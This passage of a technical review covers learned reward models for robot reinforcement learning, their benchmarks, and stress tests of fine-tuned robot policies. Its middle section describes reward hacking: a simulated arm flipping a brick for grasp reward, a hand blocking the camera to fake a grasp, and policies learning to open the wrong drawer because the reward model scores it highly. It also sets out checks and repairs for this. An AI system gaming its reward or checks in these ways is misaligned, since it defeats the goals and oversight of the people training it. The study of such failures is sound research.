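The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority, but it can also favor an instruction that leads the model to reject everything. Such an instruction scores 1.00, while one that accepts every success and 2% of the unfinished clips scores only 0.99. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the search from different starting points and keep the best result. Demo2Reward learns only from successful demonstrations, so it can teach the model that a half-folded shirt is unfinished, but not what a botched fold looks like.

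### How Robometer learns from failures

Robometer takes an instruction and a video and estimates, frame by frame, how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. It is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Training minimises the sum of three errors:

- **Progress:** In a successful demonstration, the correct progress at frame t of T is t/T. The model divides its prediction among ten bins between 0 and 1, much as RECAP's value function does.
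- **Success:** The correct answer is 1 at the end of a successful demonstration and 0 before that. Operators often keep recording after they finish, so the researchers checked a sample from each dataset to find where the task really ended.
- **Preference:** The model receives two videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better.

The progress target measures progress by elapsed time. If an operator spends the first half of a demonstration looking for the shirt's corners, the model learns that the task is half done at that point. The target is also undefined for failed attempts. Nobody can say for certain whether a robot that dropped a half-folded shirt is 20% or 40% done, but a successful fold is clearly better. Preference training uses such comparisons, so it can learn from failed attempts that have no progress labels.

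Some comparisons pair a success with a real or simulated failure at the same task. Others come from successful recordings alone. If the instruction is to fold a shirt, a video of a robot opening a drawer is labeled as the worse of the two, and its progress target is zero throughout. The researchers also rewind videos, so that a folded shirt comes unfolded and the progress target falls. Every video in a comparison has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

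The training collection, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. Datasets that mix good and bad attempts make up about 13% of it, and nearly three quarters of the recordings in those datasets come from simulators. Real failures are therefore a small share of the training data. Rewinding videos only partly makes up for this, because a shirt slipping off a table doesn't move like a video played backwards.

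Preference training still made a large difference. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured how well the model ranked attempts in unseen scenes, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (correct order). A version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding preferences raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

### RoboReward's five grades

RoboReward gives one grade for the whole attempt, based on the final state:

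| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the task |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but with a major fault or several faults |
| 4 | One minor requirement missed |
| 5 | All requirements met |

A neatly folded shirt with a slightly crooked collar might get a 4. Time isn't part of the rubric, and a tear would affect the score only if the instruction implied that the shirt should stay intact.

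Lee and colleagues chose grades after comparing types of learned reward on three simulated tasks. Policies learned much faster from predicted progress than from predicted success, and five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale. People also find grades easier to assign consistently.

Most of the source videos showed successes, so the researchers created failures by changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. These additions, together with real attempts that people had scored, produced about 45,000 training examples. Without the artificial failures, the 4-billion-parameter model's average error rose from 0.85 grades to 1.45, but its error on real robot attempts, which included natural failures, hardly changed.

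### How the models score on unseen scenes

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 examples that a person had checked. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest average error, at 0.67 grades. Among general-purpose models, GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.69, GPT-5 0.81 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.85. However, GPT-5 mini had helped create and filter the labels, and the people who checked them saw its reasoning, so the test may have favoured it.

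Errors differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 grades on one dataset to 1.37 on another. The larger RoboReward model was off by 1.39 grades on a set of two-armed tasks that included unfolding a towel, which suggests it may also score laundry tasks poorly.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used three other tests. Value-order correlation measures whether the score rises steadily during a successful video. Kendall's τ measures whether final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts correctly. If no scores are tied, a τ of 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs are in the right order. For the third test, the researchers paired every video with every instruction in a sample to see whether the reward was high only when the two matched. Robometer separated matching from mismatched pairs best.

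The test recordings came from three institutions and showed scenes that none of the models had trained on. The paper gives the number of recordings as 976 in one place and 571 in another.

| Model | Value-order correlation | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, using GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-VL, using TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.50 |
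| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

GVL and TOPReward use a general model without training it on robot data. GVL shows the model a video's frames in random order and asks how complete the task is in each. TOPReward asks the model whether the video shows the task being completed and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score.

The low scores for general models may be due more to how the models were prompted than to their ability. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash had a τ of 0.27 with GVL, but 0.60 when it received the frames in order with a different prompt. GPT-5 mini might also have done better with another prompt, since it came second in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

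### Setbacks, wrong places and hidden views

A high value-order correlation can be misleading because a model that only tracks elapsed time would get a perfect score. Liang, Lin and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 1,117 videos of policies working on real robots, with labels that fall when the robot undoes its progress. They tested 27 evaluators, including trained reward models and general-purpose models from late 2026.

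The table adds two measures to the earlier ones. "Setbacks detected" is the share of real losses of progress that the model flagged, and "correct alarms" is the share of flagged losses that were real. The general models received all the frames in order.

| Model | Value-order correlation | Kendall's τ | Setbacks detected | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | none raised |
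| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

The best general models now rank whole attempts better than Robometer does, even though they weren't trained as robot reward models. But each model in the table missed about three quarters or more of the setbacks, and most of Robometer's alarms were false. In one video, the robot knocked over the shelf it was supposed to put books on, and only five of the nine models in that comparison lowered their scores when the shelf fell.

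Wrong placements were even harder to detect. A general model often detected when the robot dropped an object, but was little better than chance at detecting when the robot carefully put it in the wrong place. Robometer did better but still missed at least half of these cases. The matching test described above might not reveal this weakness, because two different tasks are easier to tell apart than two destinations in the same scene.

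None of the evaluators could indicate when the camera didn't show enough to judge. This would matter for a shirt, where the gripper or top layer may hide a crumpled sleeve. Extra cameras helped the models designed to combine several views.

*RoboFailAtlas* (2026) describes a model that separately predicts progress, success, the type of failure, its consequences and recovery. An engineer could then treat a dropped shirt differently from a slow fold. The predictions still depend on visible evidence and on someone having labelled each kind of failure.

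### What better rewards did for robot learning

Lee and colleagues compared human and model rewards on a real robot arm. They used RL to fine-tune the same starting policy with each source of reward, then ran 20 trials per task:

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
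| Human labels | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward provided most of the benefit of human labels on the drawer, but clearly less on the monkey task.

In experiments by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, Robometer raised π0's success rate on a single-stage task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. With RoboReward, the rate reached 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Robometer also determined when an attempt ended and when the second stage started, so people only had to reset the scene.

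The researchers summarise these results as a 2.5-fold advantage over RoboReward, calculated by averaging the ratios for the two tasks. The ratio of total successes is about 2.1. Each result comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between the reward models on the single-stage task could be due to chance, but this is much less likely for the two-stage task.

Robometer was also tested with existing data. In RL on a fixed mixture of good and poor demonstrations, it gave 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative. In another test, it picked useful segments from unlabelled recordings for fine-tuning π0.5. The success rate was 4.5 times that of the next best method, partly because the other methods retrieved more failed attempts. Choosing from existing recordings is a safer use of a reward model than RL, because the policy can't produce new behaviour that exploits the reward model's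 mistakes.

Robometer was weaker at detecting failures in handling cloth. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, averaged 0.81 across seven tasks but was 0.58 for folding a towel. That was its lowest score on any task, and no better than the score from a simple measure of the policy's uncertainty.

### Using fewer people to supervise and label

HELP is designed to make better use of people's time rather than replace them entirely. One person on the floor watches twelve robots, resets scenes and presses a key when a robot needs help. A skilled teleoperator then takes control remotely, without having to walk between robots. The key presses also serve as labels for training a model to predict when help is needed.

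A reward model called VLAC-CUT then divides the robots' own attempts into segments. It keeps those that make progress or recover from a mistake, and discards those that waste time or cause a failure. Suppose a robot grabs at a sleeve three times before it folds the shirt. VLAC-CUT should discard the wasted grabs and keep the fold, so that the robot learns to fold without learning to keep grabbing, and nobody has to edit the recording.

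Zhai and colleagues report success rates of 80% to 95% on four real tasks, with 1.7 to 4.2 times the starting policy's throughput. With the same amount of human correction data, VLAC-CUT improved success 1.5 to 3 times as much as training only on the corrections did. If corrections alone added 10 percentage points, for example, VLAC-CUT would add 15 to 30.

HELP still needs people to reset scenes and make corrections, and VLAC-CUT itself required a large labelling effort to produce its dataset of about 375,000 progress labels. A label can be negative if the robot leaves the scene worse than it was before. On the team's own benchmark, VLAC-CUT's average error was 39% lower than that of the best competitor, which used GPT-5.5. Its results were less favourable on the independent benchmark, where it had the best combined score for detecting setbacks among the trained models that used one camera,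 but detected only 27% of setbacks. It also gave about half the failed attempts in two difficult groups a score typical of success. It may therefore be more useful for editing recordings than for deciding whether a task is complete.

### What fixed videos cannot test

A benchmark of fixed videos measures how closely a reward model's scores match people's labels of past behaviour. This is useful for filtering recordings or picking the best of several attempts. Lee and colleagues argue that accuracy on such videos also predicts the results of RL. In their simulated experiments, the correlation between the two was 0.83. But they measured it on three tasks, mostly with different versions of the same reward model, so it is weak evidence about models that make different kinds of mistakes.

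A low average error can also hide a mistake that training amplifies, as with the wrong-object failures described earlier, which scored too high. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose one reward model misgrades 10% of attempts at random, each by one grade. Another is always right except when the robot holds the shirt neatly above the table without putting it down, which it grades 5 instead of 1. If 2.5% of the test videos show this, both models have an average error of 0.1 grades. The random mistakes add noise without reliably giving any behaviour extra reward, but with the second model the policy can learn to get full marks by holding the shirt above the table, which is easier than finishing the task.

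Gumbsch and colleagues saw a policy exploit such mistakes when they trained a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task using rewards from an unadapted vision-language model. The model often reported success too early, for instance while the robot was still picking up the nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The effect can also be less obvious. Luo and colleagues found that training against a fixed reward model can increase both real successes and wrong-object failures.

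## Reward hacking by robots: case reports and controlled experiments

Robots have exploited faulty rewards since at least 1998, when a bicycle controller learned to ride in circles, but for a long time most of the evidence was anecdotal. Some experiments published in 2026 add a control. They train some copies of a policy on a learned reward and others on a correct one, and use a simulator to measure what each copy does.

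### A flipped brick and a false grasp

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, so they added smaller rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for stacking. Their software counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, because they assumed only a held brick could be that high.

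In one version, the software measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, so the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, without holding anything. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) retold the case, identifying the point as the brick's underside and describing the reward as based on the underside's height. Krakovna corrected the description of the reward in a reply to readers. The arm received a fixed amount once the underside passed 3 centimetres, so lifting the brick any higher earned no additional reward.

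Flipping the brick probably wasn't the best way to score. The arm had 150 time steps and collected reward at each one, so flipping could earn at most 37.5, while policies that stacked reliably earned over 100. If the other rewards were the same as in the final version, the arm flipped the brick because flipping was easier to discover. The same project produced an arm that grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, and another that never stacked because it would have lost the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. Popov and colleagues also found that the stacking reward was enough on its own when they started attempts partway through successful ones.

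In the second case, people supplied the reward by comparing short video clips, a method called preference learning. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated hand that was trained this way to grasp an object. Instead, the hand moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The reward model may have learned the judges' opinions accurately, since the judges themselves were fooled. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

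These cases show that reward hacking happens and how, but not how common it is, because neither account gives the number of training runs that ended this way. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by 2020, but their collection doesn't measure how common it is either, because people report surprising failures more often than uneventful runs. Case reports also usually lack a comparison with a correct reward, which would show whether the reward or the training algorithm caused the failure.

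### Rising reward, no success

Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on a nut-assembly task. The only reward was the output of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, which classified from video, after every step, whether the arm had put the nut on its peg. Across five training runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

The model's errors on three demonstrations help explain this. It classified 5.3% of the unfinished clips as finished, but only 0.6% of the finished ones. At those rates, a 100-step attempt that never finished would collect about five false rewards, and finishing would lower the robot's total reward.

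The algorithm could learn this kind of task from a correct reward. On four tasks from the same benchmark, including this one, policies trained on true success peaked at around 60% to 80%. But those policies received a reward only at the end of each attempt. In the nut demonstration, Gumbsch and colleagues asked for a judgement at every step to make the effect clearer, which gave the policy many more chances to collect false rewards.

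Demo2Reward rewrites the instruction until the vision-language model stops accepting unfinished demonstrations. The table shows how the model's judgements changed on four simulated tasks.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted | Finished clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Move a can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
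| Fit a square nut | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The zeros are probably optimistic, because they come from the same three demonstrations per task that Demo2Reward used to choose the wording. The new instruction for the square nut also missed 93% of finished clips, yet policies learned better with it than with the original. This suggests that a policy can learn from a reward that is often missing, as long as it is rarely given in error.

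Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40% on the benchmark that included the nut task. For pushing a mug under a coffee machine, it came close to training on true success. On a physical robot putting a lid on a pot, success after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written success check. But the robot began each attempt with the lid in its gripper, and the hand-written check tested only the gripper's position, so it would not have detected a lid that had slipped.

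Some of the new instructions were strange. One called a blue stick red, and another required a green dot near the coffee machine's spout. Wording that depends on such details may stop working when the camera or lighting changes, a risk that Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge.

A stricter threshold is a simpler precaution. In *VLAW* (2026), accepting a "yes" only when its probability was above 0.8 gave far fewer false positives than asking for a plain yes or no.

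Similar errors occur on real robots. Lee and colleagues show that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. Training on that model's scores hardly improved success on this task. This doesn't prove that the policy learned to hover, because it may have learned nothing from such an unreliable reward.

### When success and wrong-object failures rise together

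Measuring true success would have revealed the problem in the nut experiment, but Luo and colleagues found a form of reward hacking that can occur while true success is rising.

The simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A rollout succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed rollout counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The simulator measured both outcomes independently of any reward model.

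Training began with a diffusion policy that had learned only this task by imitation. It succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues trained copies of it with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 rollouts. For some copies, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success. For others, it was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points on 512 test rollouts per policy.

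| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published RL recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

After training on Robometer, the policy succeeded in about 27% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in about 25%. Wrong-object failures rose by 9 to 14 percentage points in all five Robometer runs. In the runs trained on true completion, they rose by no more than about 4 points, and the average change of 1.6 points is compatible with no change. The task, starting policy and algorithm were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference.

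Robometer's published recipe penalizes the robot for each step and ends the rollout once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer rollouts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The failures also passed it about 60 steps earlier on average, so opening the wrong drawer could end the penalties sooner.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second policy, which had already trained on both reward models. Training with Robometer raised this policy's success rate by 8.4 points and its rate of wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. They then compared rollouts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the rollouts that had originally failed for reasons other than a wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

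The behaviour also carried over to a physical robot. Policies from three runs per reward controlled a Franka arm in front of a matching cabinet, without further training. Each condition had 120 trials, most of them in rounds that mixed the policies in random order. Afterwards, Luo and colleagues tested the last policy in the table, which was trained with their proposed repair.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
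|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on re-rendered Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Wrong-object failure rates after training on Robometer and on true completion differ by 14 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25. The success rates after training are too close to tell apart. The trial shows that a fault learned in simulation can transfer to hardware. All the training took place in simulation, so the trial doesn't test training a physical robot with Robometer as its reward.

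### Why the usual checks missed it

Engineers usually check that a reward model separates successes from failures before they use it, and that the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task.

A common measure for the first check is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for successes against all failures but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures, so its scores barely distinguished the requested drawer from the wrong one.

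The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average. Wrong-object failures made up 17% of all failures, and Robometer scored 0.914 against the rest, so

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85.

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. Engineers should therefore calculate AUROC separately for each important kind of failure.

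The second check failed because successes and wrong-object failures both scored well above average, so both became more common, as the reweighting formula predicts.

To test how Robometer's scores depended on the instruction, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, rollouts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average than other rollouts (0.75 against 0.60). When it was to pick up a cup, all scores fell to 0.02 or less. Robometer could recognise the type of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. RoboReward made the same mistake by a smaller margin.

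### Predicting the failure before training

Luo and colleagues made predictions for a second task before training on it, because it is easy to fit an explanation to data after the fact. A simulated robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes usually changed which one it stacked.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, even when that cube was a decoy of nearly the same red. Training should therefore favour whichever cube was there. The results matched the predictions in all three arrangements:

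| Target's position | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

In the first arrangement, training on true success removed the wrong-object stacks, so the increase again came from the reward. In the third arrangement, Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy very low. The policy learned one preference for both decoys, and on average the target's position scored higher.

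The success rate reached 88% and 84% in the second and third arrangements. An engineer who tested only those two would have concluded that Robometer was a good reward for this task, but swapping two cubes made the policy stack the wrong one most of the time.

The same reasoning gives a check that an engineer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy on the test conditions. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 rollouts.
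2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the rollouts they could replace.

The check needs far fewer rollouts than a training run, which takes 5,040. The labels can come from a simulator or from a person watching the videos. Luo and colleagues retrained the full policy in nine studies. The check was right in all nine, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

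The last step requires judgement, though. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other rollout, so the right comparison was with the average for all rollouts. On the stacking task, it mainly replaced a correct stack, so the right comparison was with correct stacks. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, above the average for all rollouts (0.34) but below the average for correct stacks (0.73), so comparing them with all rollouts would have raised a false alarm. It may be hard to choose the right comparison for a VLA that can fail in dozens of ways.

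The check also covers only failures that someone has labelled and that the starting policy already produces, so it could not have predicted a new behaviour such as the "pushcut". It does not give the exact size of a change either. For the drawer policy trained on Robometer, the reweighting formula predicted an increase of 7 points in wrong-object failures, and the average increase over eight runs was 10 points.

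### Repairing the reward

If a reward model fails the check, training more gently isn't enough. With the second drawer policy, successes and wrong-object failures both rose at every checkpoint, so stopping early would have reduced both. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for a wrong instruction, "open the top drawer", from the score for the real one. This made the ranking worse, because Robometer scored successes even higher under the wrong instruction.

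A small classifier trained on 384 labelled drawer rollouts worked much better. Using its output as the reward raised success by 15.8 points and left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged. Multiplying that output by the score from Robometer, a general reward model, gave no further benefit on this task.

Their main repair needs no labels. After each rollout, the software loads the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames that Robometer receives. It moves every object the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, renders the frame again and gives the new images to Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show the upper drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still shut, so the robot appears to have achieved nothing.

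This lowered the average score given to wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19 and hardly changed the score given to successes. Training on the re-rendered reward then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, similar to the results of training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared.

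Two controls show that putting the objects back is what matters. In the first, the software rendered the images again without moving anything, and the stacking policies ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 rollouts. The second gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre. This was too strict for the drawers, because the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 rollouts.

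The repair depends on a simulator that can restore saved states, so it can't score practice on a physical robot. An engineer can still train in simulation and transfer the policy, as Luo and colleagues did. The software also has to identify the objects the instruction names, which is easy for "open the middle drawer" but harder for "clear the table". And if the robot has to move a box to reach a cup behind it, the software could create an image of an impossible scene when it puts the box back.

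Re-rendering also hides side effects. If the robot opens the right drawer but knocks over a glass, the new images show the glass upright. The method does not help with errors that involve the named object either, such as lifting a brick the wrong way or only appearing to grasp an object.

### Where little hacking appeared

Luo and colleagues also ran a cheaper set of experiments, in which they froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise inputs. They compared Robometer with LIV, an older model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings:

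| Task | Robometer | LIV |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 5 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Stacking, blue decoy | 0 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

With the blue decoy, Robometer added between 31 and 41 successes per 64 rollouts, and wrong-object stacks fell. LIV lowered success in all four runs of the same task. The pattern was reversed on the drawer task, although LIV didn't clearly improve success in any run. Neither model was safe or unsafe in general, so an engineer would have to repeat the check for each new task and starting policy.

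The reweighting formula predicts a reversal under strong optimisation when wrong-object failures have the highest scores, and two drawer runs with GRPO also showed it. Robometer's score rose in both runs while successes fell. In the first run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 rollouts and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In the second, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53.

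Other experiments suggest that learned rewards can work without much hacking. When π0 was trained with Robometer on a single-stage task with a physical robot, failures of every kind fell to 15% of trials, so wrong-object failures could not have grown much. The lid experiment by Gumbsch and colleagues was also encouraging, though the task was easy. *SOLE-R1* (2026) uses a video-language model as the only reward for robot RL and tests whether that model is less susceptible to reward hacking than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

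For models that answer questions about images, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the answers whose reward rose after RL and counts how many exploit the reward. Researchers could adapt this measure for robots to find out which failures RL has made more common.

It is uncertain how much the drawer result applies to the VLAs that companies fine-tune. Luo and colleagues tested two tasks, used one to eight training runs per reward, and ran hardware trials only for the drawer. Their policies were also specialists that began with success rates below 25%, so there were many low-scoring failures that training could turn into other outcomes.

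As a rough calculation, suppose a more competent VLA succeeds 90% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 5% of the time and fails in some other way 5% of the time. With the average scores from the first drawer policy (0.64, 0.61 and about 0.18 respectively), the overall average would be just under 0.62. Wrong-object failures would score slightly below that average, so mild optimisation should make them a little rarer. On the second drawer policy, however, Robometer gave wrong-object failures 0.70 and successes 0.63. With those scores, optimisation would make wrong-object failures more common even if the VLA started at 90% success.

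## Stress tests: how fine-tuned policies fail

A policy trained on a correct reward may still fail when its surroundings change. In a perturbation test, researchers take a policy that scores well on a benchmark, change one thing, such as the camera angle, an object's position or the wording of the instruction, and run the same tasks again. A person could still do the tasks easily, so a large drop in success means the policy relied on something it should have ignored.

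### Changing one thing at a time

Many of these tests build on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks on which the best policies now succeed more than 95% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO tests policies on the same tasks they trained on, with the objects moved so little that the difference is hard to see. A policy can therefore score well by repeating a memorised movement.

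*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks to create a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. For example, the camera may be up to twice as far away, or the arm may start in a different pose. The table gives success rates for three models. OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of OpenVLA, and RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with RL fine-tuning added.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA |
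|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary LIBERO) | 94.2% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0% | 31.9% | 31.2% |
| Camera | 13.8% | 56.4% | 55.2% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
| Wording | 58.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 88.7% | 88.4% |
| Background | 81.4% | 93.3% | 91.6% |
| **All altered tasks** | **53.6%** | **69.6%** | **68.4%** |

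These scores exaggerate the effect of a typical change, because the researchers removed altered tasks that all or most of their test models had solved. But the table covers only one change at a time, and pairs of changes did more damage than expected from their separate effects.

RL did not make OpenVLA-OFT more robust to any of the changes. RIPT-VLA was trained in ordinary LIBERO scenes, so its training didn't reward handling new cameras or starting poses. Those scenes also provided little training signal, because a policy that succeeds 97% of the time produces few groups of rollouts with mixed outcomes. Different teams released the two models, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

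Fei, Wang and colleagues found that the policies often ignored the instruction, which may explain why new wording reduced success only modestly. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, usually because the robot fetched the original object.

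Zhou and colleagues saw the same thing in a task where the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The robot made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx", when a can of soup stood in the bottle's place, and when the bottle was missing altogether.

### Moved objects and new goals

LIBERO-PRO includes two harder changes, which swap objects' positions or set a new goal. The table averages results over LIBERO's four groups of tasks. The figures for OpenVLA and π0.5 come from the benchmark's leaderboard, as reproduced in *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal's 2026 paper on their own small policy.

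| What changed | OpenVLA | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object appearance | 93% | 96% | 72% |
| Wording | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Table or room | 68% | 53% | 86% |
| Object positions | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| Goal | 0% | 1% | 52% |

The scores in the wording and goal rows may be misleading. Singh and Kanjilal noticed that the usual test software takes the instruction from a file name, which doesn't change when the task does. A policy may therefore receive the old instruction but be scored on the new goal. In a separate test that supplied the new instruction, π0.5 reached 26% on new goals instead of 1%, which is still poor but not a total failure.

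How far an object moves also matters. Singh and Kanjilal shifted the object the robot had to pick up and ran π0.5 200 times at each distance. The policy succeeded every time with the object in its usual place, about 91% of the time after a shift of 7 centimetres, 60% after 14 and 9% after 28. Their own policy succeeded 87% of the time after a 28-centimetre shift in one direction and 50% in the other.

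RageVLA was trained without RL, by imitating 132,610 simulated demonstrations in which nearly every object and piece of furniture had moved. It also receives a list of object positions along with images. Singh and Kanjilal didn't test the effects of the demonstrations and the position list separately, so either could account for most of the improvement.

Newer models also do much better on LIBERO-Plus than the models tested in 2025. In *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5 succeeded on 84.5% of the 10,030 tasks. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded on 87.8% overall. Its success rate was 96.2% with new starting poses but only 60.9% with new cameras.

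More varied training can largely fix the camera problem too, even without RL. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), success with altered cameras rose from 16.8% to 74.7% when the demonstrations covered many viewpoints. It reached 87.2% when training also pushed the policy to choose the same action from two views of the same moment. In *TBD-VLA* (2026), large-scale pre-training, also without RL, raised success with new cameras by 58 percentage points.

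### Reinforcement learning under the same changes

Few tests compare RL and supervised policies under the same changes on a physical robot. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) did so in *Where Success Breaks*, using three tasks: placing a block on a coaster, sweeping a cube into a dustpan and pushing a connector into a socket with about 3 millimetres of clearance. Their starting policy learned from 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task. They then used GRPO, PPO or their own method to train copies of it in a simulated replica of the scene.

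The changed conditions were a different tablecloth and background, a dimmer light from one side, and random object positions. Each figure for π0.5 below comes from 90 trials, 30 per task.

| Training | Usual conditions | Changed conditions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 real demonstrations | 67.8% | 52.2% | 23% |
| 100 real demonstrations | 78.9% | 54.4% | 31% |
| 50 real and 1,000 simulated (starting policy) | 56.7% | 41.1% | 27% |
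| Starting policy, then GRPO | 74.4% | 64.4% | 13% |
| Starting policy, then PPO | 81.1% | 67.8% | 16% |
| Starting policy, then the new method | 84.4% | 72.2% | 14% |

All three RL methods improved the policy and roughly halved the relative drop. Doubling the real demonstrations helped in the usual conditions but hardly at all in the changed ones. Because everything changed at once, we can't tell from the test which change RL helped with. Object position seems most likely, since the policies practised in simulation with random positions. In the simulated tests by Liu, Gao and colleagues, RL also helped most with changed positions and gave no extra protection against visual changes.

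The new method's lead over PPO could easily be due to chance. In the changed conditions, it succeeded in 65 of 90 trials and PPO in 61. The starting policy succeeded in only 37, so RL itself clearly helped.

### Finding where a rollout goes wrong

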